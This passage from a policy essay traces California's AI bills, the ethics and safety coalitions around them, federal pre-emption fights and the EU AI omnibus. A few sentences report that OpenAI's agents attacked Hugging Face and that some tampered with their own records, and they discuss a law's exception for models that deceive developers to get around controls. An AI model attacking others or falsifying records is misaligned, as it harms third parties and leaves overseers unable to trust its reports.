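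Zoe Lofgren made a similar complaint about priorities in a letter dated 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She was the senior Democrat on the congressional committee responsible for AI, and wrote that she rarely gave the California legislature her views on a bill. The Verge reported that seven other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. The bill still passed its final Senate vote comfortably, by 29 to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, but in May only one senator had voted against it.

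### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with the sponsors that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill put strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

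Aguirre's response for the Future of Life Institute, *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024), interprets the "furious lobbying" against the bill as proof that companies want to play by their own rules. The lobbying may well have influenced Newsom, but his stated reasons deserve a separate answer, particularly since they closely resemble ethics critics' earlier arguments.

Newsom's point about smaller models was partly one that ethics critics had made. In their 2023 brief on Europe's rules, AI Now and DAIR had wanted the law to cover modest systems. It was also a fair criticism of SB 1047. State officials could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, as the Assembly committee had pointed out. If developers learned to build a dangerous model for $50 million, the bill would not have covered it.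 Newsom did not mention that the April version covered smaller models of equal ability, or that Wiener had removed that provision to reassure start-ups.

The point about high-risk settings is closer to the industry's argument. In June, the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". Ethics advocates usually want rules on both risky applications and the underlying models. The same 2023 brief had opposed letting developers pass responsibility to their customers. An AI ethics advocate who followed Newsom's reasoning would have asked him to add duties for banks and employers while keeping those for developers of large models.

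Newsom's claim about "basic functions" was also only partly right. The bill would have required a company to test a large model even if the company planned to sell it as a customer-service chatbot. But the test was for critical harms such as help with weapons, and the same model could provide that help if a customer asked the right questions.

Newsom's later actions also suggest that the resemblance was superficial. After the veto, he convened an expert group and, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, told it to study "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". If he had thought size was the wrong thing to regulate, he would more naturally have asked about AI use by hospitals, banks and employers. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to the largest models.

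Newsom showed some concern for present harms that September by signing the digital-replica bills and several others on specific uses of AI. But AB 2930, which would have imposed general duties on automated decisions, failed before it reached him, so he never had to decide whether to accept the regulation of high-risk uses that his veto message seemed to recommend.

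## Open models and discrimination law in California

AI ethics advocates worry about the power of a few large companies and about discrimination by automated systems, and SB 1047 raised questions about both. Mozilla and other supporters of open models said the bill would strengthen the largest companies. A bill about catastrophes might also make legislators less willing to pass other AI laws, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian had expected to happen in Congress. AB 2930, a broad California bill on discrimination, failed in the same session.

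### The letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face

On 8 August 2024, three organisations that work on open models wrote to Senator Wiener: Hugging Face, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes its own models. They supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute, but had four complaints and wanted changes to the bill's "fundamental structure" (Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, 2024).

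They first objected to the bill's vague wording. It still required "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause a critical harm, and explained the phrase mainly by saying that it did not mean certainty. Their letter asked legislators to say exactly what they expected. This was a fair request, because a company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them if it later finds that it misjudged what the law required.

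The letter also argued that developers can't honestly certify what strangers will do with a model. It pointed out that a company that makes a word processor can't promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. The comparison is weak, because a kidnapper without a word processor can use a pen, whereas safety advocates were worried about models that help people do things they otherwise couldn't. A better argument behind it is that a duty to prevent misuse is much harder to meet for a company that publishes a model's weights than for one that runs the model on its own servers. The company running the servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which the company publishing the weights can't do, at least not without invading people's privacy.

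The letter's third complaint was about the compute threshold, which a new state agency could change from 2027. The letter predicted that start-ups and universities would soon pass the existing threshold, and called for the law to require the agency to update it regularly. It did not mention the bill's separate $100 million cost threshold. If computing costs fell enough for a university to train a model with 10²⁶ operations for $20 million, the bill still wouldn't have covered it.

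The letter also called the bill's definition of open-source AI too narrow, since many developers publish models under licences that forbid some uses. It suggested working with a body such as the Open Source Initiative, an odd choice because the initiative has long refused to call software open source if its licence restricts how people may use it. The letter doesn't explain what a wider definition would have changed for developers.

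The claim that SB 1047 would strengthen large companies depends on a company such as Meta deciding that publishing its best model was too risky legally. Start-ups and universities that would have adapted the model would then have to pay for access to a closed one, which would give companies such as OpenAI and Google more customers and more control. This could have happened, but because of the cost threshold, the developers with less freedom to publish would themselves have been very large, and smaller organisations would have suffered only as users. OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, which is hard to explain if they expected it to remove their competitors, though they may have thought its drawbacks outweighed that benefit.

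### What the amendments left unresolved

A week after the letter, Wiener announced his largest set of concessions. They dealt with some of the complaints better than others:

| Complaint | Final bill | How far this met the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Reasonable assurance" is vague | "Reasonable care" | Mostly |
| Developers can't certify what others will do | No new criminal liability for false certification; liability only if the model materially helped cause the harm | Partly |
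| Developers are responsible for altered versions | Someone who spends over $10 million on extensive fine-tuning takes on the duties | Partly |
| A new state agency can change the compute threshold | No new agency, but a new board with oversight of the threshold | Hardly |

The new fine-tuning threshold mainly protected businesses that adapt other people's models. If someone spent $50,000 removing a published model's safeguards, the original developer would still have had to show it had taken reasonable care to prevent this. This was the bill's hardest problem for open-weight developers, and the amendments only eased it.

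Supporters replied that the bill largely required what companies had already promised to do, a point made both by academics and in Consumer Watchdog's *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature*, written in July. The Consumer Watchdog piece also relays Wiener's point that people could already sue developers under ordinary law, and that safety precautions might help a company avoid such lawsuits. If so, the move to reasonable care added less liability for developers than the letter warned of. But SB 1047 would also have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas people normally can't sue for negligence until they have been harmed.

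In a statement after the bill passed, Mozilla acknowledged "positive changes" but still objected to the board's power over the threshold. It said AI was becoming closed and concentrated in a few companies, as the early internet did, and that the bill would make this worse. It asked Newsom to find alternatives that dealt with "concrete AI risks".

By then the two sides disagreed more about whether companies should publish certain models at all than about drafting, so no definition of "reasonable" would have satisfied both. Suppose a company has spent $200 million on a model that refuses to help make weapons, but anyone can remove the refusals in an afternoon. A safety advocate would want the law to discourage the company from publishing it. Mozilla thought publication itself made AI safer, because outside researchers and regulators can examine an open model much more easily.

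### Mozilla's earlier support for duties on developers

In April 2023, Mozilla and Hugging Face's policy director signed an AI Now Institute brief that opposed letting developers disclaim responsibility for their models. In August 2024, Mozilla and Hugging Face were lobbying against SB 1047, which would have put duties on developers.

They were mostly reacting to a different rule. Developers could meet most of the duties under discussion in Europe before publishing a model, for example by checking the training data, testing for bias and writing documentation. SB 1047 would also have required developers to guard against what a stranger might do with an altered copy, and let the attorney general seek damages if they had been careless. The August letter asked for responsibility to depend on who can cause or prevent a harm. The Future of Life Institute and the digital-rights groups had asked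 for much the same in their 2022 letter to the European Parliament.

The ransom note example compares a model to a word processor, which implies that the model is a neutral tool. That is harder to reconcile with the brief's argument that models carry risks of their own. Mozilla had either changed its position on this point or signed a brief it only partly agreed with.

The two rules also dealt with different harms. In a post introducing the letter, Mozilla (2024) called the harms covered by SB 1047 "as of now theoretical", while the 2023 brief was largely about harms that had already happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face itself two years later, but they ran mainly on a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the attack isn't evidence against publishing weights.

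### AB 2930 and its opponents

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, introduced a bill on automated discrimination in 2023, but it died in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The Assembly later passed AB 2930, which was substantially the same bill, by 50 votes to 14. Bauer-Kahan also chaired the Assembly committee that examined SB 1047.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024) describes what AB 2930 required in July. Suppose a company sells banks a tool that scores loan applicants:

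1. The company assesses the tool for discrimination before selling it, and again every year. If it finds a reasonable risk, it can't sell the tool until it has mitigated that risk.
2. It gives the bank the results. A bank that uses the tool as intended can rely on them, but one that substantially modifies the tool has to do its own assessment.
3. The bank tells applicants beforehand that it uses the tool. If the tool alone makes the decision, an applicant can ask for another procedure, where that is technically feasible.
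4. Afterwards, the bank explains the main reasons for the decision and lets the applicant correct any wrong data.

California's privacy agency could fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, and each day the company used a tool without having submitted an assessment counted as a separate violation. Public prosecutors could seek $25,000 for each violation that involved discrimination, but first had to give the company 45 days to correct the violation.

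AB 2930 thus regulated developers as well as the businesses using their tools, and it did so before anyone was harmed. For tools that make decisions about people, it was closer to what ethics advocates had wanted in Europe than SB 1047 was. The organisations that took positions on the two bills overlapped very little, though:

| Organisation | SB 1047, June 2024 | AB 2930, July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
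| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Support |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | Not listed |
| Encode Justice | Sponsor | Not listed |
| AI Now, DAIR and AlgorithmWatch | Not listed | Not listed |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Oppose |

None of the safety groups that backed SB 1047 is listed as a supporter or opponent of AB 2930. A group that wanted amendments could be missing from the list, as the California Nurses Association was, even though the analysis mentions its letter. The only SB 1047 sponsor listed in support of AB 2930 is the one that works on economic power.

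The best-known AI ethics organisations were also absent from the AB 2930 lists, although that bill was about discrimination, so their absence from the SB 1047 lists is even weaker evidence of hostility than it first appears. Civil-rights, consumer and legal-aid groups did most of the advocacy on AB 2930. Its supporters included Consumer Reports, Equal Rights Advocates and the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose Brussels arm later fought to keep discrimination among the risks covered by Europe's code of practice.

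Of the 26 opponents, 24 were companies or associations representing businesses and professions, including banks, insurers, hospitals and doctors. The finance, insurance and health care industries each asked for an exemption, arguing that existing laws already covered them. Google wanted the bill to prohibit only discrimination that was already unlawful, and Bauer-Kahan changed the definition accordingly, but Google remained on the list of opponents. Google also opposed SB 1047, evidently not because it preferred a law on present harms to one on catastrophes.

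The other two opponents were EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union's California lobbying arm. The committee doesn't give their reasons, but they probably didn't share the banks' objections. Consumer Watchdog reported that privacy advocates had criticised the bill because it overlapped with California's privacy law and because Workday, which sells software for managing staff, had helped develop it. Workday had privately circulated a model bill to lawmakers in several states. Some of its wording would have limited the rules to tools "specifically" made to control a decision, so many companies could have said their products weren't covered. Bauer-Kahan had removed that wording by July.

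### The last night of the 2024 session

The Senate Judiciary Committee passed AB 2930, but its chair, Tom Umberg, said he wouldn't vote for it on the Senate floor unless it improved, according to Consumer Watchdog. The bill was narrowed on 15 August, the day Wiener announced his concessions on SB 1047. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that it had covered housing, education, health care, finance and criminal justice, but now covered only employment. It also no longer applied to government bodies, and the attorney general and the privacy agency lost their powers under it. He cites a Bloomberg report that the changes may have been meant to cut costs.

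The smaller bill didn't pass either. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the Senate moved it to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the session ended on 31 August. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* records that Umberg requested the move. The senator who presents an Assembly member's bill on the floor often makes such requests on the author's behalf, so this doesn't prove that Umberg blocked the bill. Because no senator had to vote on it, it is hard to tell whether the bill lacked support or the author ran out of time to reach an agreement.

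### AB 1018, in 2025 and 2026

Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, which covered most of the original subjects. Its sponsors were TechEquity Action and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union, which had also supported SB 1047. Wiener voted for AB 1018 in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025).

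In September 2025 Bauer-Kahan put the bill off until the following year. CalMatters reported that this would allow more time for talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), she said the pause was "not a retreat". But objections from technology companies had helped to stop the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). CalMatters' *AB 1018* records that the Senate moved it to the inactive file at the request of Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Bauer-Kahan had announced the pause the day before, so his request does not show that he sabotaged the bill.

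AB 1018 came back in August 2026 in a much weaker form. Developers no longer had to assess their systems or pay for outside audits. They mainly had to give customers instructions and technical information, and most of the rights to an explanation or correction applied only when a decision went against someone. In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), the Orange County Business Council called these changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill because it would add another set of rules and expose businesses to lawsuits. The bill reached the Senate floor again but did not pass by the deadline, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Hospitals had opposed it through a coalition, despite concessions to health care in the August amendments.

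Each round of concessions removed duties without winning over enough opponents. A bill on automated decisions affects almost every large employer, bank, insurer and hospital, as well as the companies that make the software. SB 1047 would have applied to only a few developers, although many trade associations also opposed it.

### Did the bills compete?

SB 1047 passed the legislature on 29 August 2024, two days before AB 2930 failed, so it didn't take up floor time on the last night. It could still have used up staff time or political goodwill earlier in the summer. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that August that SB 1047 had received "far more policy attention" than AB 2930. But much of that attention was hostile.

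Comparing the years gives some idea of whether SB 1047 caused the failure:

| Year | Broad discrimination bill | Bill on the safety of advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | AB 331 died in an Assembly committee | SB 1047 not yet introduced |
| 2024 | AB 2930 failed without a Senate floor vote | SB 1047 passed; Newsom vetoed it |
| 2025 | AB 1018 put off for a year | SB 53 became law |
| 2026 | AB 1018 died in the Senate | SB 813, on independent verification, became law |

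The discrimination bill also failed in 2023, before SB 1047 existed, and it met strong business opposition in later years. Competition from SB 1047 is therefore not needed to explain the bill's failure in 2024, though it may have hurt the bill's chances. Four years are too few to rule that out, particularly since the bill got further in 2024 than in 2023.

A lack of committee time doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary*, the committee heard 80 bills in ten hearings in 2024, and 22 of the bills sent to it were about AI. It passed both SB 1047 and AB 2930. Newsom signed more than a dozen of the AI bills listed in the summary, on subjects including sexual deepfakes, political advertising and health insurers' use of AI to judge claims. The legislature could evidently regulate several present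 harms in the same year it passed a bill on catastrophes, though most of these laws were much narrower than AB 2930.

AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI publish information about their training data, which ethics advocates had been asking for since at least 2023. On 19 September 2024, the president of a voice actors' association and a fellow at an AI policy organisation sent Newsom a letter asking him to sign both AB 2013 and SB 1047, arguing that together the bills would make companies more transparent and accountable. Voice actors have an obvious reason to want to know what recordings a company has used, but SB 1047 did nothing specific for them. The letter shows that people concerned with present harms could support both bills. However, the legislature had already passed them, so the signers didn't have to choose which one deserved legislators' time.

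Competition for Newsom's approval is harder to rule out than competition for hearings. He signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53 while Bauer-Kahan was delaying AB 1018 to negotiate with his office. A governor who wants to stay on good terms with the technology industry might accept only one major AI law a year. But proving this would take evidence such as a record of a trade between the two bills, or a legislator or aide saying that one had ended the other's chances. The votes and amendments are equally consistent with Newsom judging each bill separately.

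Some narrower rules on automated decisions became law in 2026, with help from unions. SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Newsom had vetoed a different version the year before. This time, union leaders had told him that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and he signed seven of them (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). EFF, which had opposed AB 2930, counted SB 947 as a victory (Alajaji, 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*). But SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't help the rejected loan applicants whom AB 2930 was originally meant to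 protect.

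## Whether a shared opponent holds the two together

Trade associations fought both SB 1047 and AB 2930, but few advocates campaigned for both bills. The pressure grew from 2025, as companies and politicians tried to weaken or cancel existing AI laws. If a common opponent can unite AI ethics and AI safety advocates, it should have done so in these fights.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom chose three people to lead his expert group on frontier models, among them Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. The group reported in June 2025, and Senator Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor":

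| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Same compute threshold, but most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, with reasonable care to prevent harm | Company publishes its own plan and must follow it |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
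| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could die or be badly hurt |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, later 30% | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |

For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $20 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. But SB 1047's fines applied only after harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 lets California fine a large company for missing a report or breaking its own safety plan, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 also requires large companies to send the state regular summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally.

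The main weakness of SB 53 is that each company decides what goes in its own plan. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer who works on AI safety, gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies by describing its precautions briefly and in general terms. Bullock still thinks light regulation was right for a state law.

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. A "critical safety incident" generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. Some of the agents had tampered with their own records, so a regulator could argue that the exception applied, but OpenAI could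 reasonably argue that it didn't.

Wiener's later amendments also removed SB 53's requirement for independent audits from 2030 and its protection for contractors who reported dangers. An outside tester hired to probe a company's model therefore can't rely on SB 53 if the company punishes them for speaking up. Audits were the demand that the two communities had most clearly shared, in Europe and at Bletchley, so the concessions to industry removed the part of the bill that both could most easily have defended.

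### Who supported SB 53

The committee lists nine opponents of SB 53, the narrower bill, compared with 21 for SB 1047 in June 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce was now willing to drop its opposition if Wiener amended the bill. Anthropic supported SB 53, contrasting the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The Chamber and its allies complained that SB 53 overlooked small developers whose models might be dangerous, and Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

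The list of supporters has 56 entries, three of which are names for Encode, the youth group that sponsored both bills. These categories are approximate:

| Type of organisation | Supported SB 1047, June 2024 | Supported SB 53, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety groups | 13 | 15 |
| AI Now, DAIR and AlgorithmWatch | 0 | 0 |
| Digital-rights and privacy groups | 0, plus 2 if amended | 3 |
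| Unions | 1 | 3 |
| Companies and investors | 20 | 8 |

The coalition had moved away from start-ups and towards unions, privacy groups and organisations that protect children online. Oakland Privacy, which had wanted changes to SB 1047, supported SB 53 outright. So did TechEquity Action, which works on technology's effects on workers and tenants. The list of supporters also includes two safety groups, Redwood Research and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. It does not include DAIR, AI Now, Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation or the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had co-sponsored SB 1047. The Action Fund is unlikely to have turned against safety laws, so a group's absence from the list doesn't prove much about its position.

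TechEquity Action and SEIU California were on record supporting SB 53 in the same month that AB 1018, the discrimination bill they sponsored, ran into trouble. This suggests they didn't see the bills as rivals, though it doesn't show that they planned anything with Redwood Research. Most of the organisations on the list acted in parallel, since each could file its position alone.

Economic Security California Action was again a joint sponsor of the bill, this time with Encode and the Secure AI Project, a safety group. The alliance behind SB 1047 had therefore survived a veto and a rewrite, and its new bill became law.

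New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have given companies 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. According to Bullock, the transparency rules New York eventually enacted are substantially the same as California's. Illinois has since passed a similar law that does require audits. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts these three states as having enacted laws on frontier models.

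### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on a US House committee added a provision to a budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing their own rules on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. This pre-emption would have made Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination unenforceable, along with a future SB 53.

This gave the two communities a reason to cooperate that they hadn't had in California, where each could ignore the other's bill. Like the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles, they only wanted to stop something, so they didn't have to agree on what a good law would contain.

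Demand Progress, a left-wing campaign group, organised several of the joint letters. The first was Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which about 140 organisations signed. In November, Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill, and more than 250 organisations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The signers included:

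| | Letter of 19 May 2025 | Letter of 19 November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI ethics | DAIR, Data & Society | AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society |
| AI safety | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Alliance for Secure AI |
| Works on both | Encode | Encode |
| Digital rights and open models | Access Now, EPIC, Mozilla | Access Now, EPIC, Mozilla |
| Unions and women's groups | SEIU, National Organization for Women | SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, National Organization for Women |

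This is the clearest joint action by the two communities in the United States. DAIR had said nothing publicly about SB 1047, but it twice signed the same text as a safety group. Mozilla had lobbied against SB 1047 but was now defending California's power to pass such a law. Data & Society signed letters asking for "safety, fairness, and accountability", although its policy director had warned in 2023 against campaigning under the label "AI safety".

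The text helps explain why so many could sign. Nearly all of it concerns discrimination, children harmed by chatbots, biased healthcare decisions and deepfakes. Cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons appear at the end of a list of possible abuses. A safety advocate might have wished for more, but unlike the letter to Rishi Sunak, this one does not dismiss their concerns as speculation. The May signers also admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree" about other parts of the budget bill, but said that on this provision "we are united".

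Safety groups were still a small minority of the signers, and neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Center for AI Safety signed either letter. But in late June, after two senators had rewritten the ban to last five years and exempt some laws, the institute joined Data & Society, Access Now and Demand Progress in asking the Senate to remove the ban. Encode led a separate letter in May with children's groups, which 77 organisations signed, according to Common Sense Media (2025). Concern for children's safety probably did more to bring these groups together than any theory about AI.

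The Senate rejected the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1, as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) recounts. It is hard to say how much the advocates contributed, because state officials had also complained and many Republicans had their own reasons to protect state laws on children and musicians. Three weeks later, Demand Progress and its allies told President Trump that there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". Congress left the ban out of the defence bill as well, but in December Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

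### Offers to trade one law for another

An alliance against pre-emption could split if Congress offers one member something it wants in exchange for overriding state laws that matter to another. Supporters of pre-emption could offer, for example, federal protection for AI whistleblowers, which many safety advocates want. A coalition of whistleblower groups rejected that exchange in advance, in a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025). The groups supported the protection but opposed any deal that "trades" it for pre-emption. They pointed out that reporting a company accomplishes little if the company is no longer breaking any law.

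In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more serious offer in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use AI.

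The draft offered safety advocates a lot. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents, as in California, and could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. Bullock adds that a federal agency would have licensed the auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest, which he considers much stronger than anything a state could do. He also sees gaps in the draft, which protected whistleblowers only if they reported a breach of federal law and left unclear what would happen to a company that ignored its auditor.

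Under the draft, ethics advocates would have kept state laws on discrimination by employers and banks but lost some laws on developers. Trahan's office said the draft would pre-empt AB 2013, California's law on training data, and part of a law on watermarks. The office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" rather than pre-empted, because the draft contained a federal version of them.

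The draft also threatened states' power to require testing, though less obviously. It defined development to include evaluating a model before release and deciding whether it was safe enough, so a state that required developers to test their models for racial bias before release might have been regulating development. States could still have regulated a bank that bought a biased model, but AI Now and DAIR had opposed that division of responsibility in Europe.

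The draft therefore came closer than anything else in these American fights to a bargain that protected one side's provisions at the other's expense. Two safety groups rejected it anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation called pre-emption a "generational mistake" and ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but objected that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection, which aren't his organisation's main subjects.

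Steinhauser's statement is good evidence that the alliance was more than one of convenience, but safety groups also had their own reasons to refuse. States could not have passed a stricter frontier law for three years, while the models kept improving. Safety groups may also have doubted that the Trump administration would enforce the federal version.

Bullock, who called the draft "net-negative as written", predicts that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support or at least accept a version with "one-to-one" pre-emption. Under that version, Congress would override only the state laws on catastrophic risk and replace them with equally broad federal ones. He expects child-safety groups to come to accept it too. Such a deal wouldn't betray anyone, since the state laws on discrimination and training data would survive, but the ethics groups would have fewer allies against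 the next pre-emption bill.

Other opponents didn't want a narrower version. In a June letter, more than 130 groups, including SEIU, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America, asked congressional leaders to reject the bill, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. The groups wrote that states were "the only enforcers in the country" protecting the public from AI. The letter and the two safety groups' statements made many of the same points, but they seem to come from separate campaigns.

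The Democrats who led a House commission on AI also had doubts, saying that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Tech Policy Press, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

### Congress in December 2026

In July 2026 the draft's provisions on audits and transparency became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

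By 4 December there were three main proposals on frontier models, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What else it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
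| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards, makes developers liable for a model's unintended actions against others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Eighteen months earlier, a House committee had wanted to cancel state AI laws without putting much in their place. The joint campaign against pre-emption probably contributed to the shift, as did the attack on Hugging Face and improvements in the models.

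Ethics advocates could support these bills without giving anything up, because the bills leave state laws alone. But they have little in the bills to campaign for, since the main provisions concern dangerous models. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm would still depend on state law.

Voters heard more about present harms. Candidates in the November midterm elections talked about job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the news site Transformer judged that AI safety groups had done well and industry groups badly, although AI didn't seem to decide many races. So the winning candidates have some reason to pass laws on both kinds of harm. Whether they address both in one bill will show how far the alliance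 extends beyond defending the states. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The European omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI, a set of amendments it said would simplify the AI Act. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the Council gave final approval in July, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

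The most important change was a delay to the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the deal set separate dates for systems that are risky because of how people use them and for AI inside regulated products. For the first group, negotiators had been working towards 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, which would give employers another 16 months before their hiring software had to comply. Companies already selling tools that generate images or text also got until December 2026 to mark the output as artificial.

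Digital-rights groups and AlgorithmWatch opposed the omnibus together. In April, according to the newsletter Superintelligence Europe's *The decisive week* (2026), ARTICLE 19 and 40 other organisations wrote to Parliament and the Council to complain that the proposal removed transparency requirements and left people unprotected from biometric identification and from AI in schools. After the deal, nine organisations asked lawmakers to reject it in a statement in Amnesty International's *EU* (2026). They included EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, but no safety group. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) and AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* share some passages word for word, so these organisations evidently drafted them jointly.

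Safety advocates were mostly busy with another part of the Act, its rules on general-purpose models. That spring, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, one of the think tanks that had defended discrimination's place in the code of practice, argued that the rules already gave the EU's AI Office a legal basis for some oversight of Mythos. His article appears in Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, which also covers the omnibus talks at length. This coverage shows that the institute was following the talks closely, but not that it was campaigning against the omnibus.

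Both sides could share one demand, to be consulted on how officials apply the Act, because it was useful to everyone and committed nobody to a view about which risks matter. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum through which civil society can give this advice. Seven months after applications closed, the Commission still hadn't set it up, and 35 organisations and researchers asked the AI Office for a timetable. They said a working forum could have tested the omnibus properly, whereas the Commission had held "Reality Checks" mainly with industry. Farrell also wanted a stronger forum.

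The two sides probably campaigned separately mainly because the omnibus didn't threaten them equally. The Greens in the European Parliament welcomed the survival of the rules for models such as ChatGPT, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* (2026). A safety group in Brussels could ignore the omnibus and keep nearly everything it had won, whereas the American moratorium would have blocked every kind of AI law.

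The two sides didn't have quite the same opponent either. Talks broke down in April over machinery and medical devices, which Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and Parliament's centre-right wanted other laws to cover instead of the AI Act. That mattered a great deal to industrial companies but little to the AI labs that worry safety advocates.

Some rights campaigners see governments as their main opponents. Rodelli and Chander (2025), in *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality*, wrote about predictive policing, border surveillance and public money for military AI. They objected to treating the problem as "a fight for the best version of the AI Act". A campaigner whose main concern is the border police gains little from an alliance against AI companies, and may be uneasy with safety advocates who want a strong state to control AI.

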